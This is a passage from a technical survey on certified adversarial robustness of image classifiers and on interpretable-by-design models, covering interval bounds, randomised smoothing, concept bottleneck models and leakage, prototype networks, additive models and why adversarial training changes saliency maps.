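Interval bound propagation replaces each input value with the range of values that an attacker could give it, then calculates the resulting range for every neuron, layer by layer. It suits the per-pixel limits common in adversarial training. Take a neuron that calculates $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.2$, with inputs of 0.5 and 0.3 that an attacker can change by 0.1. The first input can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second from 0.2 to 0.4. The neuron's lowest value combines the smallest first input with the largest second one, and its highest value does the opposite:

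$$2(0.4) - 3(0.4) + 0.2 = -0.2 \qquad\qquad 2(0.6) - 3(0.2) + 0.2 = 0.8$$

Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, so the next layer receives a range from 0 to 0.8. The final layer produces a range of possible scores for each category. If the lowest possible score for the correct category is above the highest possible score for every other category, no permitted change can make the network choose the wrong one.

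The ranges are safe but often too wide, because the method does not track which inputs produced them. If a later neuron subtracted this one from an exact copy of itself, the true result would always be zero, but the calculated range would run from −0.8 to 0.8. Over many layers, such errors can make the final ranges useless. More precise methods bound each neuron's output with straight lines. In *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, Han and Kim (2025) trace most of the remaining error to neurons whose range before ReLU includes zero. They replaced some of these with linear functions in an adversarially trained network and then trained it further, which improved its certified robustness.

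Gowal and colleagues used the ranges during training instead. For each image, they gave the correct category its lowest possible score and every other category its highest, then calculated the usual loss on these pessimistic scores. Training was unstable without a gradual start, so they began with only the ordinary loss and a limit of zero, then slowly raised the limit and the weight of the pessimistic loss until the two losses counted equally. Calculating the ranges takes about as much computation as two forward passes, much less than a seven-step attack. Training also adjusts the network to keep its ranges narrow, so this crude method gives fairly accurate bounds.

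On CIFAR10 with a limit of 8/255, this raised the best certified accuracy for a single network from 21.8% to 32.0%. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with a limit of only 1/255, it reached 6.1%.

Networks trained mainly on worst-case ranges lose much of their clean accuracy, so newer methods combine the ranges with attacks. De Palma's method also uses a second network as a teacher. He first trains the teacher adversarially, without any concern for proofs. The student network, which has the same design, then learns from scores partway between those the attack produced and the worst ones its ranges allow. An extra term in the loss pulls the student's last internal layer towards the teacher's values for the unaltered image. The results on CIFAR10 were:

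| Limit | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Attacks only (teacher) | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | Attacks and ranges | 79.8% | 69.0% | 63.5% |
| 2/255 | Attacks, ranges and teacher | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Attacks only (teacher) | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | Attacks and ranges | 54.1% | 36.1% | 34.9% |
| 8/255 | Attacks, ranges and teacher | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% |

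The teacher helps a little at 2/255, but at 8/255 the only clear improvement is one point of clean accuracy. At 8/255, the student's certified accuracy is within 1.4 points of its accuracy under attack. The true robust accuracy must lie between the two, so a better proof could raise the certified figure by at most 1.4 points. The network fails on most images under attack and classifies only 55% correctly when there is no attack.

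Certified accuracy against perturbations of size 8/255 has risen by about 3 points since Gowal et al. (2018), although De Palma's networks have only seven layers. De Palma notes that Lipschitz methods do better at this perturbation size and suspects that ReLU networks may have a basic limitation there.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing needs no calculation inside the network. A program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each and asks the network to classify them all. The most common answer becomes the answer of the whole system. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change smaller than the following radius can alter it:

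$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $p_A$ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and $p_B$ is the probability that it gets the second most common. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

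The guarantee works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues worked out which network would lose votes fastest as the cloud moves. In this example, a change of 0.3 would at worst reduce the winning share from 90% to 75%, and it would take a change of 0.64 to reduce it to 50%.

Brau and colleagues show that this is a Lipschitz guarantee in another form. If $\Phi^{-1}$ is applied to the probabilities of two answers, the difference between the resulting values can change by at most $2/\sigma$ per unit of distance. In the example, $K$ is therefore 4 and the difference is 2.56, which gives the same radius of $2.56/4 = 0.64$.

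The theorem holds for any network, but the radius is only useful if the network classifies noisy images well. Ordinary training data contains almost no such images, so Cohen and colleagues added the same kind of noise to the training images. Other researchers place a denoising program in front of a classifier that is already trained. Stronger noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, which lowers accuracy on clean images.

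Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a deep network, so the guarantee is statistical. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a cautious lower estimate of $p_A$, which left at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a wrong certificate. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, while classifying it without a certificate took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. The number of copies also limits the certified radius, which cannot exceed about 3.8 times $\sigma$ even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer.

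In return, smoothing works with large, ordinary networks. On a sample of 500 ImageNet photographs, a smoothed 50-layer network had 57% clean accuracy and 37% certified accuracy at radius 1. LipNeXt, seven years later and with two billion parameters, has 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. That seems too strict as a general rule. A developer can reduce the chance by using more copies, and LipNeXt leaves over three-quarters of photographs without a correct, certified answer at radius 1. The delay is a more serious obstacle for a system that has to certify its decisions in real time.

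### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. A classifier that gives every image the same answer would receive a certificate for all of them. Researchers measure certified accuracy on test images with known labels, so they can exclude stable mistakes, but a system in use has no labels to check against.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that an attacked image can also have a certificate. Suppose a photograph of a pig has a certified radius of 0.4, and an attacker moves it a distance of 0.6, to a point where the network answers "airliner". The altered photograph could have a certified radius of up to 0.2, within which the network would keep giving the wrong answer. Attacked images may tend to have smaller radii, but Cullen and colleagues found no theory to support using this as a test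 for attacks. They also warn that attackers who can see the certificates learn where not to search, and recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

They conclude that today's certificates may offer "more security theater than actual security". This is a fair criticism of treating a certificate as a general mark of safety, but it does not weaken the guarantee within the stated threat model. If the proof and the software are sound, no later attack within that model can reduce certified accuracy, which is an advantage over accuracy measured by running attacks.

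The threat model is narrow, however. Slightly rotating a photograph or shifting it sideways changes many pixel values, so the result usually falls far outside the certified radius even though a person sees the same picture. A small change can also alter meaning. Brau and colleagues describe certificates for text based on the number of edits to a sentence. Inserting "not" is a single edit, but it can reverse the sentence's meaning, in which case a classifier that kept its old answer would satisfy the certificate and be wrong.

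Software errors can also invalidate a certificate. The proofs assume exact numbers, but computers round them. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found cases where rounding in the network invalidated certificates from a program formally proven correct for exact arithmetic. Someone who controlled the network's parameters could make that program issue false certificates for ordinary test images. Murray's remedy is to bound the rounding error separately and allow for it in the certificate. Brau and colleagues report a similar problem in the original software for one well-known Lipschitz method. It certified a digit classifier on 98.42% of test images at a radius of 1.58, but researchers found more adversarial examples within that distance than the certificates allowed.

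## How is a model built so that its explanation is part of the calculation?

A certificate can guarantee that a network's answer will not change, but it gives no reason for the answer. To make the reason part of the calculation, the designer has to restrict the kind of calculation the network can do. Most of the designs below add up separate contributions, as a linear classifier does, but replace the pixels with something a person can recognise.

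### Weights that change with the input

The self-explaining network of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola calculates

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

One part of the network, $h$, measures how strongly each of a small number of concepts is present in the input. Another part, $\theta$, gives each concept a relevance score for that particular input. The model multiplies each concept's strength by its relevance score and adds the products to get the output. A classifier has a separate set of relevance scores for each category.

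This formula alone does not make the network readable, because $\theta$ can be a deep network whose relevance scores vary arbitrarily with the input. Suppose there is one concept, equal to the input, and its relevance score also equals the input. The output is then the square of the input. At an input of 3, a small increase in the input raises the output by about six times as much, although the relevance score of 3 suggests three times.

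The penalty that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add to the loss measures this discrepancy:

$$\lambda\,\left\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_h(x) \right\rVert$$

The first term is the true gradient of the output. The second is the gradient the output would have if the relevance scores stayed fixed. $J_h$ contains the derivative of each concept with respect to each input value. In the example, the two gradients are 6 and 3, so the penalty is $3\lambda$. The penalty would be zero if the relevance score were constant.

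The network learns the concepts itself, without anyone naming them in advance. One penalty trains it to reconstruct the input from the concepts, and another encourages it to use only a few at a time. The user sees a bar for each concept's relevance, beside the training images in which that concept is strongest. In a digit classifier, one concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes and another for stylised 2s. When a CIFAR10 network mistook a deer for a ship, its explanation suggested that the blue background caused the error.

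The penalty reduced accuracy on handwritten digits only slightly, from 99.11% without it to 98.7% at its strongest setting, but digits are an easy test. The CIFAR10 network reached 78.56%, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider normal for its size, though this is far below the accuracy of the networks in the earlier sections.

In return, the explanations were more stable. When they added faint noise to a digit, the predicted probability changed by no more than 0.0001, but the post hoc explanations they tried changed visibly. Their own network did much better on a measure of this stability, which is expected because it was trained with a closely related penalty.

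A reader still has to guess what each concept means from a few pictures, and may guess wrong. The concepts may also differ from those that specialists use. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tried to use the internal values of a self-explaining network to predict ten features that radiologists look for in knee X-rays. The average error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for networks trained on those features directly.

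### Named concepts that a person can correct

The first part of a concept bottleneck model, $g$, predicts the named concepts, and the second, $f$, uses only those predictions, so the whole model is $f(g(x))$. Suppose the second part gives one species of bird this score:

$$\text{score} = 4 \times (\text{blue wings}) + 1 \times (\text{yellow legs}) - 2.5$$

For one photograph, the first part gives 0.2 for blue wings and 0.9 for yellow legs. The score is 0.8 + 0.9 − 2.5 = −0.8, which the usual conversion $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns into a probability of 0.31. A birdwatcher can see that the wings are blue and only look dark because they are in shadow. She changes 0.2 to 1, which raises the score to 2.4 and the probability to 0.92. Koh and colleagues call such a correction an intervention. We can use the same arithmetic to answer hypothetical questions. For example, if the legs had not been yellow,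 the original probability would have been 0.15.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, the first part learns to predict the concepts from images, and the second learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. Sequential training is the same except that the second part learns from the first part's predictions, so it can adapt to their errors. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

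$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x), c_j\big)$$

where $L_Y$ measures the error in the answer, $L_C$ measures the error in each concept, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. They tested all three on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no attributes, and on knee X-rays that doctors had graded for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3:

| Training | Accuracy on birds | Typical error in knee grade |
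|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 80.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 82.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy by at least 2.4 points on the bird task but did not lower it on the knee task. Radiologists grade arthritis using the same ten features, so the concepts in that task contain nearly everything the answer depends on. The sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the X-rays to match the ordinary network. A network that predicted the bird attributes as a side task, without having to use them, reached 83.8% accuracy, but correcting those attributes would not have changed its answers.

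To test interventions, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with their true values. Correcting two of the ten knee features cut the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training did best when all ten were corrected, because the second part of the model had learned from true values. But when joint training gave the concepts too little weight, corrections slightly increased the error, because the values the second part had learned to use no longer matched the concepts' names.

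In most of the bird models, the second part received raw scores, which have no upper limit, so no particular score means "certainly present". Koh and colleagues therefore used the 95th percentile of each score's training values for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". A joint model that used probabilities responded better to corrections, but its accuracy without corrections was only 77.6%.

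The corrections came from the datasets' own labels, not from birdwatchers or radiologists taking part in the tests. In the bird dataset, every bird of a species had the same attributes, decided by majority vote. A full set of corrected attributes therefore nearly identifies the species, and Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic.

### Concept leakage

The scores passed to the second part of the model can carry more information than the concept names describe. Suppose the first part always gives blue wings a score of 0.21 for one brown species and 0.19 for another. A reader would conclude from either score that the wings are probably not blue, but if the second part has large enough weights, it can use the difference to tell the species apart. This problem, called concept leakage, makes the explanation unfaithful even though the answer depends only on the displayed scores.

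One way to detect leakage is to use concepts that should be useless for the task. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes a network that must decide whether a digit is odd or even using only the concepts "4" and "5", with data that contains no 4s or 5s. If continuous scores predict the answer better than scores rounded to yes or no, the concepts are probably wrong for the task. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a similar test on artificial data, where the concept labels contained no information about the answer. A bottleneck model still achieved high accuracy with continuous scores, but with rounded scores its accuracy fell to about 0.5, the level expected from uninformative concepts.

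Rounding is therefore the simplest remedy, but *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) notes that it lowers accuracy. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, state that rounded concepts leak *more* than continuous ones. That conflicts with the artificial-data test and is hard to accept as a general rule, because rounding a number cannot add information to it. However, a large set of yes-or-no values can still carry a hidden pattern. Independent training is another defence, because the second part learns only from true labels and so cannot learn what else the scores contain. Leakage may explain some of the four-point gap between independent and joint training on birds.

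In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace the problem to the loss function, which rewards each score for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for carrying other information. They measured leakage by training a separate program to predict properties missing from the concept list, such as an object's horizontal position. They then calculated what share of the uncertainty about a property disappeared when this program received the model's scores as well as the true concept labels. On pictures of simple objects, a bottleneck model's scores removed 28.1% of the uncertainty, and an ordinary network's internal values removed 35.0%. On bird photographs, both removed 3.8%.

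Their remedy adds a third term to the joint loss. For yes-or-no concepts it amounts to

$$\gamma \sum_j (z_j - t_j)^2$$

where $z_j$ is the score for a concept and $t_j$ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. This pushes the score for every blue-winged bird towards the same value, which leaves little room for other information. The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty:

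| Penalty | Accuracy, birds | Leakage, birds | Accuracy, simple objects | Leakage, simple objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary bottleneck) | 77.6% | 3.8% | 99.9% | 28.1% |
| Weak | 78.3% | 3.4% | 92.7% | 10.7% |
| Medium | 77.4% | 2.8% | 46.0% | 6.7% |
| Strong | 73.5% | 2.4% | 24.9% | 0.0% |

The penalty eliminated the measured leakage on the simple objects. The evidence on birds is weaker because each leakage figure has a margin of error of about one percentage point. Accuracy on the simple objects fell sharply because the listed concepts left out information the task required. About three-quarters of the original 99.9% accuracy had depended on that information. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this drop should not count against the method, but *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends leakage.

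Both positions are reasonable for different uses. If a doctor has to justify a diagnosis by the named findings, leakage defeats the purpose of the model. Someone sorting holiday photographs would probably accept a partial explanation in exchange for the accuracy. Leakage can also interfere with corrections, because replacing a concept score deletes any other information it carried. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting many concepts in an ordinary bottleneck model could increase its error. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini and Chakraborti (2025) propose two measures that a developer could use to anticipate this, one for information about the answer that leaks into the concept scores and one for information that leaks between concepts. They report that both strongly predict how a model behaves when someone corrects it.

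Even without leakage, a concept's name may be wrong. Sinha and Zhang describe an experiment where researchers covered the part of an image that contained a concept, and bottleneck models still gave a value for it. The models may have inferred it from the rest of the image. A person can inspect how a bottleneck model gets from concepts to an answer, but the network that computes the concepts from pixels is as opaque as any other deep network.

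### Concepts without hand labelling

Koh and colleagues needed a value for every concept in every training image, which is expensive when only specialists can supply it. Later methods use a language model to suggest concepts and a model trained on images and text to detect them. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) shows the user a bar chart in which each bar is a concept's score multiplied by its weight. For a red-headed woodpecker, the longest bar was "a red head", and the absence of "a rosy breast" also counted in favour of that classification. But a language model that has never seen the training images may propose concepts that no photograph can show, such as "warm to the touch", which one list included for a set of skin photographs.

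In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) take the concepts from a network that has already learned the task. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the original network's internal values as a list of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. For each feature, they show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly and ten that do not, and ask for a short description that does not mention the category. For each concept, GPT-4.1 then labels about 1,000 images as showing it or not, in grids of 25 to save money. They then freeze the original network and train two new layers on top of it, one that predicts the named concepts and one that adds them up to choose an answer.

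Naming and labelling cost about 16 US cents per concept, or roughly $44 for the 278 bird concepts and $424 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts. The method begins with a finished network, but its explanation counts as built in because the new model has to compute every answer from the concepts. The explanation covers the new model's decisions, which may differ from the original's.

De Santis and colleagues limit leakage by limiting how many concepts contribute to an answer. For each image and category, they count the concepts needed to make up 95% of the total contribution, and they adjust the final layer until the average is five:

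| Task | Original network | Concepts from the network | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The explanations can reveal mistakes. The model labeled one photograph "basal cell carcinoma" mainly because of the concept "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", but the lesion was not basal cell carcinoma. Setting that concept to zero produced the correct answer.

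De Santis and colleagues also tested for leakage by replacing the concepts with random words. An earlier method could mark a concept as present only in images of the categories assigned to it, so learning a concept was almost the same as learning a category. With random words, that method nearly matched the accuracy of the ordinary bird network while using only one or two "concepts" per answer. In the new method, real concepts did better than random words when an average of three to five contributed to each answer, but the advantage disappeared at ten or more. Random words still did far better than chance, so limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage but doesn't remove it. In MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*, De Santis says that "black-box models that are not interpretable still outperform ours".

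A network's own features may also be hard to name. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied sparse autoencoders for models that handle both images and text, and found that most of the features were hard to interpret, hard to use to steer the model, or both. De Santis and colleagues treat each name as a guess for a similar reason. They train a new concept layer on labelled images instead of attaching the names directly to the features.

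### Matching examples

Some visual features are easier to point at than to name. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a prototype model whose prototypes are parts of training photographs. It needs only the ordinary category labels, without concept names or marks showing where anything is.

The network first turns the photograph into a grid of patches, each represented by a list of internal values. It compares every patch $z$ with every prototype $p_j$ and keeps the closest match. The score for category $c$ is then

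$$s_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\; \mathrm{sim}\!\left(\min_{z} \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2\right)$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ turns a small distance into a high similarity and $w_{cj}$ is the weight of the prototype for that category. If a photograph has a similarity of 5 to a red crown with weight 1, and a similarity of 2 to a striped wing with weight 0.5, the two contribute 5 + 1 = 6 to the score. The user sees the matching area of the photograph as a heatmap, the training photograph that the prototype came from, and the number of points the match was worth.

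Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet's accuracy is comparable to the same network's without prototypes, and that several ProtoPNets combined come close to the best deep networks. *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (2024) gives an accuracy of 87.27% for a later version, Gen-ProtoPNet, and 88.54% for its ordinary baseline. According to *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), prototype networks are harder to train than ordinary ones.

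The network measures similarity between internal values, so two patches that it scores as similar may not look alike to a person. According to the review of medical imaging, noise and the marks left by JPEG compression can distort the similarity scores. A match also doesn't show whether colour, shape or texture made the patches similar. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a method to explain the prototypes, but this makes part of the explanation post hoc again.

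### Rules that fit on a set of graphs

When the inputs already mean something to a person, such as age or blood pressure, a model does not have to invent concepts. An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Suppose a model of disease risk has a constant of −2, and its curves give 1.1 for an age of 70 and 0.4 for a blood pressure of 150. These three numbers add up to a score of −0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.38. A linear classifier is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

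Explainable boosting machines learn these curves from very small decision trees. Every curve starts flat. The training program takes one input, uses only that input to fit a tree to the remaining errors, and adds a small fraction of the result to the input's curve. It cycles through all the inputs in this way thousands of times. Since each tree uses one input, the sum of an input's trees is a stepped curve that a developer can plot. The full set of graphs is the whole decision rule, whereas a self-explaining network's explanation covers its behaviour only near one case at a time. A doctor could notice that the curve for age drops suddenly at 65 and ask whether that reflects the disease or the way the hospital collected its data.

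The restriction prevents the model from capturing effects that depend on a combination of inputs. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when two switches are in the same position and "no" otherwise. The two "yes" cases require $f_1(0)+f_2(0)$ and $f_1(1)+f_2(1)$ to be high, while the two "no" cases require $f_1(0)+f_2(1)$ and $f_1(1)+f_2(0)$ to be low. No choice of curves can do this, because the two "yes" scores add up to the same total as the two "no" scores. Explainable boosting machines can therefore include a few terms that depend on two inputs, which a developer can plot as a coloured grid. Allowing many such terms, or terms with three inputs, would make the model unreadable.

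Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's results give an idea of how much accuracy is lost by using a linear classifier, the simplest additive model. In predicting the risk scores that a commercial program had given to criminal defendants, the linear classifier reached 78.54% accuracy and their self-explaining network reached 82.02%. Replacing the classifier's straight lines with curves might recover some of that difference, but it would not help much with photographs, where a single pixel means almost nothing alone.

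### Telling the network what to ignore

A network can also give correct answers for bad reasons. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared in one kind of place in the training photographs, then shuffled the places in the test photographs. An ordinary network classified 37.3% of the test photographs correctly, while a joint bottleneck model classified 51.8% correctly. Species share concepts such as wing colour, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds during training and the model was less likely to associate it with any one of them.

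Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, attack the problem through the loss and leave the network's design alone. A person marks the parts of each training input that should not matter, and training penalises the network if its output is sensitive to them. In simplified form, the loss is

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \sum_i A_i \left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

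where $s$ is the network's output and $A_i$ is 1 for an input that the person marked as irrelevant and 0 for any other. Suppose a linear classifier adds 2 × (wing pattern) and 3 × (green background), and someone has marked the background as irrelevant. The extra term is $9\lambda$, and the only way to lower it is to reduce the weight of 3. The classifier may then do worse on photographs where the background happened to give the right answer, but it will depend less on a clue that could disappear elsewhere.

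Ross and colleagues report that models trained this way generalised much better when test conditions differed from training conditions. They also describe a version for cases where nobody knows what to mark. It trains several classifiers that reach their decisions in different ways, so an expert can choose between them.

The user sees an ordinary gradient map, in which the marked areas should now be faint. This makes explanation-guided training easy to add to an existing design, but its guarantee is weaker than that of a bottleneck or an additive model. A small gradient shows only that slight changes to the background have little effect on the output near the training images. Large changes to the background may still alter the output, as with the defences that hid their gradients from attackers.

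## Does training for robustness also improve explanations?

Adversarial training changes a network's gradient map as a side effect, whereas explanation-guided training does so deliberately. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel as a picture. These pictures mostly look like noise for ordinary image classifiers, but tend to follow recognisable shapes and outlines for adversarially trained ones.

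Researchers call these perceptually aligned gradients. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) reports that they also appear after randomised smoothing and after training that penalises large gradients, so the effect seems to come from robustness in general rather than from one training method. If a program repeatedly changes an image by following these gradients to raise a robust classifier's score for "dog", parts of a dog begin to appear, although nobody trained the classifier to generate images.

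### Why the gradients change

Tsipras and colleagues attribute the effect to the features a network learns to use. In their example, one strong feature is either +1 or −1 and matches the correct category 95% of the time. There are also 10,000 weak features, each averaging +0.03 in one category and −0.03 in the other, with random variation of about 1. A single weak feature gives the right answer only 51% of the time, but averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the variation, and a classifier using the average is correct 99.9% of the time.

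An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can turn an average of +0.03 into −0.03 and vice versa, which makes the averaging classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this data has at most 19% robust accuracy. The averaging classifier's gradient map would be spread faintly over 10,000 inputs, while the other classifier's map would show a single bright point.

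Tsipras and colleagues add that people do not notice the small changes that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore, so the network's features should become more like the ones people use. On this account, losing informative but fragile features both makes the network's gradients readable and lowers its accuracy on clean inputs.

Another explanation is geometric. Etmann and colleagues proposed it in 2019, and it concerns the distance between an image and the boundary where the classifier's answer changes. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and no constant, this distance is

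$$\frac{|w \cdot x|}{\lVert w \rVert} = \lVert x \rVert \, |\cos\theta|$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the weights and the image. Take an image with just two pixels, 0.6 and 0.8, whose length is 1. With weights (1, 0), the boundary is 0.6 away. With weights (0.6, 0.8), it is 1 away, which is the furthest possible, and the weights are now a copy of the image. The weights are also the gradient, so pushing the boundary away makes the gradient look more like the input. This is exact only for linear classifiers. It also explains a resemblance to the whole image, including the background, whereas a useful explanation should pick out the object.

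Srinivas and colleagues start from the fact that natural images are a tiny part of all possible images. Neighbouring pixels in natural images usually have similar values, for instance, while those in random noise do not. Suppose two pixels are always equal in natural images, and two classifiers have the scores $3x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$. If both pixels have the value $t$, both scores are $2t$, so the classifiers agree on every natural image and have the same loss in ordinary training. But an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.1 can move $3x_1 - x_2$ by 0.4 and $x_1 + x_2$ by only 0.2. Adversarial training would therefore favour $x_1 + x_2$. Its gradient, (1, 1), changes both pixels together, as natural images do. The gradient of the other classifier, (3, −1), raises one pixel and lowers the other, which leads to images that never occur naturally.

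They call the set of natural images a manifold, and they call a classifier robust off the manifold if unnatural changes have little effect on it. For very small random noise, they prove that this robustness is equivalent to having a gradient that points in natural directions. In the example, the gradient (3, −1) has 80% of its squared length in the unnatural direction, and unnatural changes cause 80% of that classifier's average squared response to noise. Both percentages are zero for $x_1 + x_2$.

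Srinivas and colleagues also separate the part of an image that determines its category, such as a bird, from the rest, such as the sky behind it. They prove that the gradient of the most accurate possible classifier involves only the bird. They hypothesise that real robust networks approach this ideal, and support the hypothesis with experiments. Adversarial training penalises sensitivity in every direction alike, but to tell real photographs apart, the network must remain sensitive to the natural differences between them. Too much robustness would remove this sensitivity as well, and they describe a regime of "excessive robustness" with different effects on alignment and accuracy.

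*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest account of why the maps are sparse, meaning that most pixels have values close to zero. It shows that training against per-pixel attacks acts as a penalty on the sum of the gradient's absolute values. In a linear model, for example, weights of (1, 1) and (1.4, 0) have almost the same length, so they are about equally vulnerable to an attacker with a limit on straight-line distance. But an attacker who can change each input by 0.1 can move the score by 0.2 with the first set of weights and by only 0.14 with the second. Training against per-pixel attacks therefore favours a few large weights over many small ones.

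Their proof covers two-layer networks trained with a variant of adversarial training that resembles TRADES, as the amount of data and the number of neurons grow and the attacker's limit shrinks to zero. But their experiments on CIFAR10 and ImageNet show the same pattern in deep networks. Training with a straight-line limit did not make gradients sparser on the measure they used, while even a small per-pixel limit made them noticeably sparser and left clean accuracy close to that of ordinary training. This suggests that much of the change in the maps does not come from giving up useful features, which fits the accounts of Lunk and Srinivas better than that of Tsipras.

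These explanations are compatible, since a network could both stop using fragile features and stop responding to unnatural changes. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) adds a broader explanation, based on the set of all images that a network would classify as, for example, a bedroom. For CLIP, a well-known model, typical images in this set look like noise to a person. The set has far more dimensions than the set of images a person would recognize as a bedroom, so almost any photograph is close to some image that the network puts in the wrong category. More robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions, as the paper predicted, but this correlation can't show that having fewer dimensions caused the robustness.

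### Readable maps and faithful maps

A noisy gradient map can be accurate. If a network reacts to scattered pixels, a map of scattered pixels correctly describes its response to tiny changes. Adversarial training changes the network so that its response is simpler, which makes the map readable. However, a readable map can still leave out much of what produced the network's answer.

In the example with two equal pixels, a third classifier with the score $2x_1$ also gives $2t$ on every natural image, and a per-pixel attack of 0.1 moves its score by 0.2, the same as for $x_1 + x_2$. Its map would highlight $x_1$ and ignore $x_2$, which carries exactly the same information. The map would be faithful to the classifier, but a reader might conclude that $x_2$ carries no information about the category.

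Early reports of the effect relied on how the maps looked. Srinivas and colleagues instead measured how similar a classifier's gradients are to those of a model trained to generate images. This measures how natural a map looks without asking people, but it doesn't test whether the map identifies what the classifier used. Lunk and colleagues measured sparsity, which doesn't test this either, because a map could highlight only a few pixels, all of them irrelevant to the classifier's decision.

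Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured plausibility and faithfulness separately. They trained networks on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes), CIFAR10 and ImageNette (ten ImageNet categories). To measure plausibility, they had 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rate gradient maps from 1 to 5 without knowing which network each came from. To measure faithfulness, they removed the pixels that a map ranked highest and recorded how fast the network's accuracy fell. They ran this test on plain gradients and on integrated gradients, which average the gradient at many points between a blank image and the original image.

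| Measure (higher is better) | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: the map gives enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Students: the map makes me trust the answer | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Faithfulness of plain gradients, Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness of plain gradients, CIFAR10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
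| Faithfulness of plain gradients, ImageNette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Faithfulness of integrated gradients, Fashion-MNIST | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness of integrated gradients, CIFAR10 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
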